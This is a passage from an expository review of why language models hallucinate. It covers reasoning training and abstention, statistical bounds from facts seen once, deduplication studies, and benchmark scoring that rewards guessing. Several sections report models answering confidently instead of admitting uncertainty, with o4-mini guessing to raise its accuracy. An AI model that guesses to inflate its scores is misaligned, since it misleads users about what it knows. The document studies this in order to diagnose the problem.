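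The two reasoning models behind this 24 per cent drop had no reinforcement learning of their own for reasoning, although the figure is often quoted as an effect of it. Their developers fine-tuned them to imitate chains of thought written by stronger models. The drop may be inherited from those stronger models, or it may come from imitating text that nearly always ends in an answer. Either way, it counts as an effect of supervised fine-tuning, and it resembles the problem Huang and colleagues raise about training examples that never decline to answer.

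A further experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, using copies its developers had released after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last stage reduced abstention. The final model still abstained more than the untuned base model on most kinds of question (the exception was questions whose context lacked a key detail), so the two earlier stages must have added more abstention than the last one removed.

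That result qualifies the surveys' claim about forced answers. Huang and colleagues wrote that "traditional" fine-tuning forces a model to respond, and their reasoning is sound when the training examples contain no refusals. Tülu 3 shows that fine-tuning doesn't always do this. By late 2024, an open model could be more likely to abstain after fine-tuning and preference training than before.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Huang and colleagues describe a similar gap between belief and output in their discussion of sycophancy. In reasoning models, the gap more likely arises because training never rewarded them for acknowledging that a problem was unsolvable.

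### Three training recipes and factual recall

A model may also give more false answers because it has become worse at recalling facts. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* by testing reasoning models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier quiz. They grouped the models by training method. Some were fine-tuned on long chains of thought and then trained with reinforcement learning, and others had only one of these steps. The table shows some of their results, with the comparison model's accuracy first and the reasoning model's second.

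| Recipe | Comparison model and reasoning model | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-32B-Base, GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
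| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.1-8B, R1 distillation | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-32B, R1 distillation | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both quizzes. All eight models trained with only one stage lost accuracy on at least one quiz and had a lower average across the two. Yao and colleagues conclude that using both stages together reduces hallucination, while using either one alone increases it.

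They identify two faults in the chains of thought. In flaw repetition, the model repeats the same mistaken idea, sometimes until it runs out of space. In think-answer mismatch, it reaches one conclusion but states another. For example, when asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model settled on Freddie Keppard, the expected answer, but then named Fred Hager. On SimpleQA, both faults were most common in DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning. Flaw repetition appeared in 17.8 per cent of its wrong answers and a mismatch in 4.6 per cent. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages, the figures were 5.6 and 1.0 per cent. So even in DeepMath-Zero, more than three quarters of the errors had some other cause.

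The conclusion is provisional because the study measures accuracy, which falls whether a model states a falsehood, declines to answer or never finishes. One of the published examples of flaw repetition ended with no answer, which is a failure but not really a hallucination. A model that switched from guessing to abstaining would score lower on accuracy while making fewer false statements.

The comparisons also differ from recipe to recipe. Yao and colleagues did not retrain any models, so they had to use the ones developers had released. None of the models with both stages shares a starting point with any of the single-stage models, so the difference between recipes could partly be a difference between model families. Only one of the four two-stage comparisons, that of GLM-4-Z1-32B, uses an untuned base model. DeepSeek-R1 is compared with a version of DeepSeek-V3 that had already been fine-tuned.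 Qwen3-32B is compared with itself, with thinking switched on and off, which tests the effect of thinking rather than training.

Their calibration results follow the same pattern as the accuracy figures. They asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but grew by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B, which was only fine-tuned.

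A second experiment is much less convincing. Yao and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct. They report that the probe did worse on single-stage models and infer that these models' internal states had partly stopped reflecting their uncertainty. But nine of the ten published probe accuracies are identical, to the decimal place, to the same models' accuracies on TriviaQA. A probe that predicted "correct" every time would produce those numbers, and so could a mistake in compiling the table. Either way, the experiment isn't evidence against the finding that reasoning models' internal states distinguish unsolvable problems from solvable ones.

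If training for reasoning lowered accuracy by overwriting stored facts, the models whose parameters changed most should have lost the most accuracy. On average, DeepMath-Zero's parameters changed less than 1/200 as much as those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, yet DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA while GLM-4-Z1-32B gained nearly 3. This makes wholesale forgetting an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't prove that the facts survived, because small parameter changes can do a lot of damage in a neural network.

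The ranking of training recipes reverses for models that work with images. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. All eight did worse than their starting models on tests of what a picture shows, and those trained with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did worse than those trained with reinforcement learning alone. On the visual questions in the paper's own benchmark, the four 7-billion-parameter models trained only with reinforcement learning scored between 60 and 63 per cent, and the two trained with both stages scored 56 and 59 per cent.

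Yao and colleagues' quizzes test facts held in memory, where a long chain gives the model more chances to retrieve the right one. Liu, Xu and colleagues instead tested faithfulness to an image the user supplied. They found that their reasoning models paid less attention to the image and more to the words of the instruction than the original models did, and that this shift grew as the chain got longer. The two-stage 7-billion-parameter models also wrote the longest chains on visual questions. That would explain why training that helps with recall could hurt on these questions, but the evidence is limited. All the models derive from one family, and the researchers call their conclusions observational because they did no retraining.

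The evidence therefore doesn't show that any recipe is generally safe. For text, it suggests, but doesn't establish, that single-stage training does damage. No comparison holds the starting model fixed, so it is unclear whether adding the second stage repairs that damage.

### Longer thinking

A reasoning model differs from an ordinary one in both its training and its long chain of thought, so comparing them does not separate the two effects. Several studies have kept the training fixed by varying how long a single model's chain of thought could be.

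The results from 2025 were mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues gave R1-Distill and s1 larger thinking budgets and found that accuracy on reasoning tasks rose while abstention generally got worse. Yao and colleagues found that switching on thinking in Qwen3-32B raised accuracy from 5.8 to 6.7 per cent on SimpleQA and from 61.1 to 65.1 per cent on TriviaQA. With images, reasoning chains of moderate length worked better than very short or very long ones.

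In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. They built more than 60,000 names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a supposed conference called Methods in Intelligent Human, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of over two trillion tokens. In some prompts they asked whether the thing exists. In others they took its existence for granted and asked what it means, when it began or where it was found. They counted any answer other than an abstention as a hallucination and calculated the hallucination rate as a share of all questions.

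The two models that Jung and Gonen class as reasoning models hallucinated far more often than Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model. Averaged over the four kinds of question about invented terms, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B hallucinated on about 45 per cent and GPT-OSS-20B, at its low reasoning setting, on about 47 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for Qwen. But when GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to medium reasoning, its average fell from 47 to 29 per cent, and its rate on invented names of events and works fell from 51 to 42 per cent. Jung and Gonen suggest that the extra tokens help a model retrieve stored knowledge, which might also help it detect when there is none to retrieve.

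Both halves of this result need caution. Jung and Gonen did not compare the reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and hallucination rates vary widely among ordinary models. Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, hallucinated on 69 per cent of the questions about terms, more than either reasoning model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google trained to reason but which the paper lists separately as a proprietary model, hallucinated on 14 per cent. The fall at medium effort covers only responses that reached a final answer. At that setting GPT-OSS-20B often wrote until it hit the length limit, and if it did so mostly on questions where it would have invented something, part of the improvement comes from leaving those responses out.

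Newer models provide stronger evidence that thinking time is not the cause. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on small simulated worlds. A program tracks the true state of each world, so it can mark answers automatically. In the grid world, the model reads a description of rooms and objects and answers questions about them. For causal questions, it has to predict an outcome, such as whether a path will still be passable after rising water covers another row of tiles. The table gives the share of all answers that were wrong.

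| Thinking budget | GPT-5.5, all questions | GPT-5.5, causal | Claude Sonnet 4.6, all questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 24.5% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| Low | 5.0% | 25.9% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 25.3% | 7.7% | 24.0% |
| High | 4.8% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 25.9% |
| Maximum | not tested | not tested | 8.1% | 27.1% |

GPT-5.5's overall rate barely changes with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets slightly worse, almost entirely on causal questions, and most of the change appears at the lowest reasoning budget. Liu, Gangal and colleagues suspect that a long simulation gives the model more opportunities to invent an intermediate step. On questions where the correct answer can be that the evidence is insufficient, both models change by less than one percentage point.

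Results from their other two settings show that the effect of thinking depends on the task. In chess, which requires following a position through many moves, thinking cut GPT-5.5's error rate from 48.3 to 0.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 39.7 to 19.8 per cent. Part of that gap is an artefact, because models without thinking generally had only 256 tokens for their response, while thinking models had about 16,000. On questions about long records of software work, both models became more accurate with thinking. However, GPT-5.5 got worse at recognising unanswerable questions at most thinking budgets. It got 80.8 per cent of them right without thinking, 76.9 per cent at the medium setting and 84.3 per cent at the high setting. The researchers interpreted the decline as reasoning interfering with abstention, but there were roughly a hundred such questions, so the drop at the medium setting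 amounts to about four answers.

These experiments can't rule out that training for reasoning did harm. GPT-5.5 with its thinking switched off is still a model that OpenAI trained to reason, and any habit of guessing it acquired in training would be present at every thinking budget. A flat line across budgets shows only that longer chains of thought don't add to the problem.

### A fourth training stage

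The case for adding verifiable rewards to the surveys' list of causes rests mainly on two experiments, those of Song and colleagues and the Tülu 3 comparison. Both test the same model before and after training and find that it abstains less afterward, as expected from how the reward is calculated. The largest model in either experiment has 8 billion parameters. Frontier developers rarely publish their rewards, and there is no equivalent test of a model such as o3. This kind of training would produce o3's pattern of more right answers and more wrong ones, but the pattern doesn't establish that the training caused it. OpenAI later succeeded in training GPT-5's reasoning version to admit failure, which suggests that large developers no longer use the basic reward alone, if they ever did.

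Tests made up entirely of unanswerable questions are also biased, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. A drop in refusals on such a test may therefore come with more correct answers elsewhere, and a user might accept that tradeoff. But results on invented concepts are still relevant to real ones, especially rare ones. Across their eight models, abstention rates on non-existent concepts correlated strongly with those on rare real concepts (0.755) and only weakly with those on common ones (0.322), so a model that invents a date for a fictitious conference will probably do the same for an obscure real one.

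Huang and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning and human feedback cause hallucination is true but incomplete. They could hardly have included the effect of training for reasoning. Tülu 3 introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024, the same month the survey's second version appeared, and the experiments on abstention followed in 2025.

The surveys' causes should include training for reasoning, as a fourth training stage after human feedback. The fault at this stage is a reward that gives the same score to a wrong answer and an abstention, applied to problems that all have answers. The entry shouldn't be labelled "reasoning", since the same models often do better with more time to think. The existing entry on fine-tuning needs a smaller addition, because developers now also fine-tune models on chains of thought written by other models. In the two cases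 that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, the fine-tuned models abstained less than the models they started from.

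## Bad and missing data as causes: the statistical account

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, by Huang and colleagues, traces hallucinations to the data a model learns from, as well as to the later stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The training text may contain misinformation and social bias, which the model then reproduces. The text may also lack the fact a user asks for, because that fact is rare, recent or under copyright. Huang and colleagues call the limit of what a model has learned its knowledge boundary.

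The survey's first version, from 2023, has examples of errors from both bad and missing data. Many texts credit Thomas Edison with inventing the light bulb, so a model trained on them does too. A model summarising a news item about a Dr. Kim adds that the scientist comes from South Korea, which the item does not mention. A model asked for a biography of George James Rankin, a little-known politician, describes him as an educator.

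For bad data, Huang and colleagues recommend filtering, which includes choosing reliable sources, showing the model factual text more often (up-sampling) and removing repeated documents (deduplication). They write that filtering "works directly at the source of hallucinations". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained on perfectly accurate text would still hallucinate, so false training text is not the only source.

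### Errors from error-free text

Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. It uses a test in which each item must be labelled as valid or not. Half the items are valid statements, drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can be used for this, because it assigns a probability to every text, and a text can be labelled valid if its probability is above some cut-off.

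Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and assume that the training text contains none of them. Their Theorem 1 is then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training distribution that does.

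The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of mislabelling an item. One is accepting an error, which the classifier does when the error's probability is above the cut-off. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, because E equally likely errors share half of it. The model writes an accepted error with probability above 1/E, so that error adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

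The classifier can also reject a valid statement because its probability is too low. If 30 per cent of the training distribution lies below the cut-off, those statements make up 15 per cent of the test, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. If δ is zero, 30 per cent of the model's own output also lies below the cut-off. Valid statements below the cut-off can make up only a small share of the model's output, at most V/E, because there are at most V of them and the model writes each with a probability of at most 1/E. At least 30 per cent minus V/E of the output is therefore false.

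For many facts V/E is tiny. A person's birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 wrong ones (ignoring leap years). Pretraining should also keep δ small. If a model put too much probability on responses above the cut-off, scaling their probabilities down would match the training text better and reduce the loss, which pretraining minimises. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the loss's slope under this rescaling, so δ is zero at a minimum of the loss.

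An example shows how much the bound depends on δ. Suppose the training text omits one person's birthday, people who state the birthday always give the right date, and an abstention also counts as valid. Here is the bound for each of three possible models.

| Response to the question | δ | Lower bound on error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 365 dates, equally often | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
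| Always the same wrong date | 1 | none | 100% |
| Always an abstention | 1 | none | 0% |

The bound is almost exact for the model that spreads its guesses evenly. It places no limit on the other two, although one of them is always wrong. A large δ makes it possible for a model to avoid errors but does not guarantee that it will.

Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a weak measure of miscalibration, which readers may confuse with miscalibration in the usual sense. A chatbot that perfectly judged its chances of being right, and abstained whenever they were poor, might still have a large δ because it would abstain more often than the writers of its training text did.

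### Facts that appear once

Theorem 1 is hard to apply directly because nobody knows a real model's misclassification rate. Theorem 3 replaces that rate with something one could in principle count. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. Formally, each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others.

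The singleton rate is the fraction of training examples that state a fact found exactly once in the training data. With N training examples, and E now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the theorem is that with a probability of at least 99 per cent

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate appears here because it estimates how much is missing from the training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If one example is removed from the training set, its fact is missing from the rest only if the example was a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore roughly the chance that one more example would contain a new fact.

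For unseen facts, the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats each answer as if it were chosen after training. It can do this because a model's output cannot depend on an answer that was not in its training data. A classifier built from the model can then do no better than a coin toss on those questions, so it gets about half of them wrong. The factor of 2 in Theorem 1 doubles that half to give the full share of unseen facts.

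In an example using birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates, the singleton rate is 20 per cent and δ is zero. The last column of the table comes from the other half of Theorem 3, in which Kalai and colleagues describe a learning method with δ = 0 and an error rate no higher than the figure shown.

| Training examples | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for their method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
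| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Most of the correction to the bound comes from the term containing N, which subtracts 1.5 percentage points at 100 million examples and 11.8 points at one million. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the lower bound drops to zero. In the main text, Kalai and colleagues write that a singleton rate of 20 per cent should produce hallucinations on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. That figure omits the correction terms; with them, the bound reaches only about 19.5 per cent, even with unlimited data. N is also smaller than the size of a web corpus might suggest, because in this example it counts only statements of birthdays.

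The 20 per cent is a share of statements, not of people. If a collection has 100 birthday statements, 80 about Einstein and 20 about people mentioned once each, the singleton rate is 20 per cent, even though 20 of the 21 people are singletons. The error rate is weighted by frequency too: it is an average over questions that come up as often as they do in the training data, so someone who asks only about obscure people should expect far more errors.

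The learning method behind the upper bound memorises every fact in its training data, including those that appear only once, so the theorem does not imply that the model gets the singletons wrong. The method errs only on facts missing from the data. On those, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because the people who wrote that text abstained when they lacked the answer, which has no connection with which answers the model lacks.

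### The earlier bound and what it left unexplained

Before the 2026 paper, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, for a model that writes without a prompt and never abstains. They call a fact that appears only once in the training data a monofact, and their bound is the monofact rate minus miscalibration and small correction terms. The bound assumes that claims missing from the training data are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) describes this as a model having no reliable signal, outside the text it has seen, for telling facts from hallucinations.

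Kalai and Vempala used the bound to predict which kinds of fact a model should get wrong. Their standard example is a post about what somebody had for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts state something found nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. By contrast, few titles of research articles should appear only once, because authors list them on their websites and several indexes repeat them. There is therefore no statistical reason for a model to make them up.

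Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. The singleton rate gives only a lower bound on errors, so these cases don't contradict it, but it doesn't explain them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their example of a poor model is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the previous two. It must make the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after the same words beginning with "He", so it gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

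The statistical account also does not cover unfaithful summaries. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for them, because a system could check each summary against its source and discard any that fail.

The surveys and this theory drew little on each other. Kalai and Vempala refer readers to Huang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Ji and colleagues for a fuller list of causes. Their preprint came out in November 2023, the same month as the first version of Huang and colleagues' survey, so that version could hardly have used it. The second version appeared a year later, after a leading theory conference had published the result, but Huang and colleagues still did not use it in their advice on filtering and deduplication, even though the bound complicates that advice.

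### Repeated examples and deduplication

If a developer deduplicates the collection of 100 birthday statements so that each person appears once, 21 statements remain, all of them singletons, and the singleton rate rises from 20 to 100 per cent. This increase alone doesn't show that deduplication makes a chatbot worse, because no fact has disappeared and users will still ask about the same people. Real deduplication is also less thorough than this, since it removes copied or nearly copied text but leaves most independent restatements of a fact in place.

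Miao and Kearns (2025) addressed the question more directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on lists giving an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They set the monofact rate by changing how often facts repeated. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This is consistent with the theory, because its lower bound on the hallucination rate subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

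Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies. Data with fewer monofacts again produced fewer hallucinations. They also deliberately repeated some examples. When they showed T5-Small 5 per cent of the examples ten times in the last third of training, at a monofact rate of about 28 per cent, hallucination fell by roughly 40 per cent. They conclude that their results challenge the practice of deduplicating everything.

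The 40 per cent figure comes from the experiments with T5. Repeating examples late in training helped both T5 models but made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Repeating them at the start instead cut the GPT-2 models' hallucination by 8 to 10 per cent. That smaller figure is more relevant to most current chatbots, which, like GPT-2, use a single network that continues a text. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the models.

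A more important limitation is that the experiment measured the hallucination rate in biographies that the models wrote without being asked about anyone in particular. Repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it produces them more often and produces material it has learned poorly less often. It doesn't learn more facts, so a user with a particular question would gain little. When the researchers asked T5-Small for specific details, its accuracy stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, while the model trained normally kept improving slowly.

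Huang and colleagues had described the harmful side of the same effect in 2023, calling it "duplication bias". In their example, the training data keep repeating a list of red fruits that starts with apples. A user asks for red fruits other than apples, and the model lists apples anyway. Overproducing familiar statements can make a model's free writing more factual but also make the model less faithful to instructions. The survey's advice to up-sample reliable text could have both effects, since up-sampling means repeating the text. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that their method may bias a model towards the repeated facts, and that too much repetition could damage its ability to generalise.

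Their paper is good evidence that the monofact rate affects hallucination in small models on artificial data. It isn't wholly independent evidence, because the journal lists its reviewers as "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala. The paper is a weak argument against deduplication because the study didn't involve deduplicating a realistic collection of text and then questioning the resulting model.

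### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests that hallucination has no solution. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli claimed that it has none in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), but their argument adapts diagonalisation, a method from the theory of computation, and does not rely on rare facts.

In outline, one lists all the models under consideration and all possible prompts. One then defines the right answer to prompt 1 to differ from model 1's answer, the right answer to prompt 2 to differ from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 50 is then wrong on prompt 50 and every later one. However good the models are, some set of right answers makes each of them wrong on infinitely many prompts.

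This proves that no computable model can be right about everything in every possible world. It gives no error rate, and a model may fail only on prompts that nobody would ever write. The proof also depends on defining hallucination broadly, as any response other than the right answer. "I don't know" therefore counts as a hallucination unless it is the right answer.

OpenAI rejected the claim that hallucination is inevitable in a September 2025 post accompanying the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The preprint describes a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala had already warned readers in their own paper, despite its title, not to conclude from the result that hallucination is inevitable.

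Xu and colleagues show that no model always gives the right answer, but a model can still avoid giving false ones, as OpenAI's example shows. If a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement, as most people use the word, OpenAI is right. But its example is an easy case, because somebody gave the database system a list of the questions it can answer. A chatbot that takes any question has to work out for itself whether it has the answer, and the proof doesn't show that it can do this well.

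The result that calibrated models must hallucinate applies only while a model stays calibrated in the sense of δ, and developers can train it not to be. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce, show good calibration on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. They interpret this as a trade-off between calibration and hallucination, in which the model becomes less calibrated but hallucinates less. The tests are consistent with that interpretation, but they measure confidence on a multiple-choice exam, which is not the quantity in the theorem.

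### Bad data, missing data and the bound

The theorems can't be used to calculate how often a real chatbot should hallucinate. They apply to a model that has finished pretraining and still matches its training text, whereas o3 and its successors have had a great deal of further training. Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation, based on how benchmarks are scored, for why that training has not removed the problem. The theorems also assume that each fact can be written in only one way and is unrelated to the others. Real facts are often partly predictable, since a person's name is evidence of when and where they were born. Counting singletons across a web-sized collection would require recognising the same fact in thousands of wordings, and none of these papers attempts it.

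The results still support the survey's claim that bad data causes hallucination, but they also show that the claim is incomplete. Huang and colleagues are right that false text can cause hallucinations, since a model that faithfully reproduces its training data will repeat popular mistakes. Yet even with error-free training data, a pretrained model has to guess about facts the data omits. Filtering can remove the Edison mistake but can't supply a missing birthday, and a strict filter that discards local notices and obituaries may remove the only text that gives someone's birthday.

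The claim about knowledge boundaries still holds, and for rare facts it is now quantitative. In 2023, researchers could say only that models do badly on questions about obscure people. Theorem 3 relates the error rate to a property of the training data and gives the conditions under which the relation holds.

The singleton rate does not estimate how many recent or copyrighted facts are missing, because it works only if the training examples are a random sample of the facts people will ask about. For example, counting singletons in a collection that ends in June cannot show how much happened in July or how much a publisher withheld. The coin-toss step of the proof still applies, because a model cannot know an arbitrary fact it never saw, regardless of why the fact was missing.

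## Benchmarks as neutral measures: how scoring rewards guessing

The pretraining theorems explain why a model starts out inventing facts it never saw, but not why it still does so after further training aimed at correcting such errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks that developers use to compare models, most of which give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

### Benchmarks in the surveys

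In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues describe hallucination benchmarks as "appropriate testbeds" for measuring how much models hallucinate. They review many of these benchmarks but don't list scoring among the causes of hallucination. They write that the benchmarks typically use multiple-choice questions scored by accuracy, or open questions marked by people or other models. Their account of these methods doesn't mention how the benchmarks score a model that declines to answer.

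Some of the benchmarks the surveys review do allow for abstention. FreshQA has 600 questions, of which 150 rest on a false premise that the model should correct instead of answering. Others are less neutral than the word "testbed" suggests because some of their questions were selected using particular models' errors. TruthfulQA filtered part of its set by removing questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, and one section of the Chinese benchmark HalluQA keeps only questions that ChatGPT and another model consistently got wrong. This filtering makes the models used for it look worse than later models.

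Zhang and colleagues came closer to the later argument about benchmarks when they reproduced Schulman's table of rewards, which penalizes wrong answers. But the table covers rewards during training, while the later argument is about the scores developers use to compare finished models. Those scores can affect a model's successors even if nobody trains on them directly.

### Why a high score requires guessing

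Kalai, Nachum and colleagues first made the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint dated 4 September 2025. It starts with the grading of leading benchmarks, most of which use plain accuracy with no penalty for errors, so the best strategy for a high score is always to guess. Developers use these scores to choose between data, architectures and training methods, and over time they will tend to keep whatever produces models that guess.

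The claim that scoring rewards guessing is a special case of the guessing rule, in which wrong answers carry no penalty. Kalai and colleagues state it as a theorem, though they call the proof trivial. The theorem assumes only that every abstention scores 0 and that, from a finite list of plausible responses, at least one scores 1. Some response then has a chance above zero of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

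A model that guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. It will still score higher on accuracy than a model that says "I don't know" every time.

The theorem assumes that some answer other than an abstention is correct, so it doesn't apply to questions whose listed answer is that nobody can tell. Some benchmarks contain many such questions, including BBQ, a test of social bias. One BBQ question describes two people of different religions running from the place where a bomb was planted, then asks who probably planted it.

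Developers can end up favoring models that guess without any bad intentions. Suppose a developer has two versions of a model with identical knowledge. On a four-option exam of 100 questions, both can answer 70 correctly and would do no better than chance on the other 30. If one version abstains on those 30 and the other guesses, the first scores 70 and the second averages 77.5. A developer who looks only at the score will release the second version and may conclude that it has more knowledge.

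### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common this kind of grading is. Two, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a test of their own. Three tests appear on both combined leaderboards, so the four leaderboards cover ten different benchmarks.

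| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench | Partial on WildBench, none on the rest |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, BBH, MATH (level 5), MuSR | None |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam | None |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. It uses a language model to mark responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could easily get 3 or 4.

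Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, for instance to decide whether two mathematical expressions are equal. These graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, so even an incorrect guess can earn a point. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that always answered wrongly with zero confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

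The ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for prominence. HELM has hundreds of other tests, including BBQ, and some give credit for abstaining. These limits don't weaken the argument much, because it concerns the scores that developers advertise. The preprint quotes the statement in Stanford's 2025 AI Index that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

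The tasks on these benchmarks are more of a problem. Most of the ten benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, mathematics or programming. A blind guess is most likely to score on multiple choice, where it might succeed one time in four, and almost never scores on a question such as a stranger's birthday. So the incentive to guess is strongest on the tests least like the conversations in which people complain of hallucination. For these benchmarks to cause invented biographies, a habit of answering has to carry over from exams to open questions. Song and colleagues' experiment makes this plausible, since training on mathematics alone reduced refusals on factual questions, but in that experiment the developers' reward acted on the model directly.

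### o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

The main example in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post published with the preprint, compares two of the company's own small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The first two rows below give its rates. Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the *Nature* version, which calls the newer model GPT-5-mini. Rates are shares of all questions, and the last two columns apply the scoring rule with error penalties of 0 and 1.

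| Source and model | Accuracy | Errors | Abstentions | L = 0 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI post, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| OpenAI post, o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −0.51 |
| *Nature*, GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| *Nature*, o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −0.56 |

o4-mini has the higher plain accuracy in both sets of figures. In the post's figures, it gives 2 more right answers per 100 questions than the newer model and 49 more wrong ones. A penalty of about 0.04 points per error is enough to reverse the ranking, or about 0.08 with the *Nature* figures. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero fits that order, so a score consistent with the rules would nearly always rank the newer model higher.

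With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, both models score below zero, and a program that declined every question would score higher than either.

The two-point lead in the post is also fragile, because OpenAI's published accuracies for o4-mini on this test range from 20 to 24 per cent. The larger gap in the *Nature* version is statistically significant, but a further run shows that o4-mini was ahead because it guessed, and probably not because it knew more. When the question stated that only correct answers earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, slightly above the 20.2 per cent that o4-mini scored with the same instruction.

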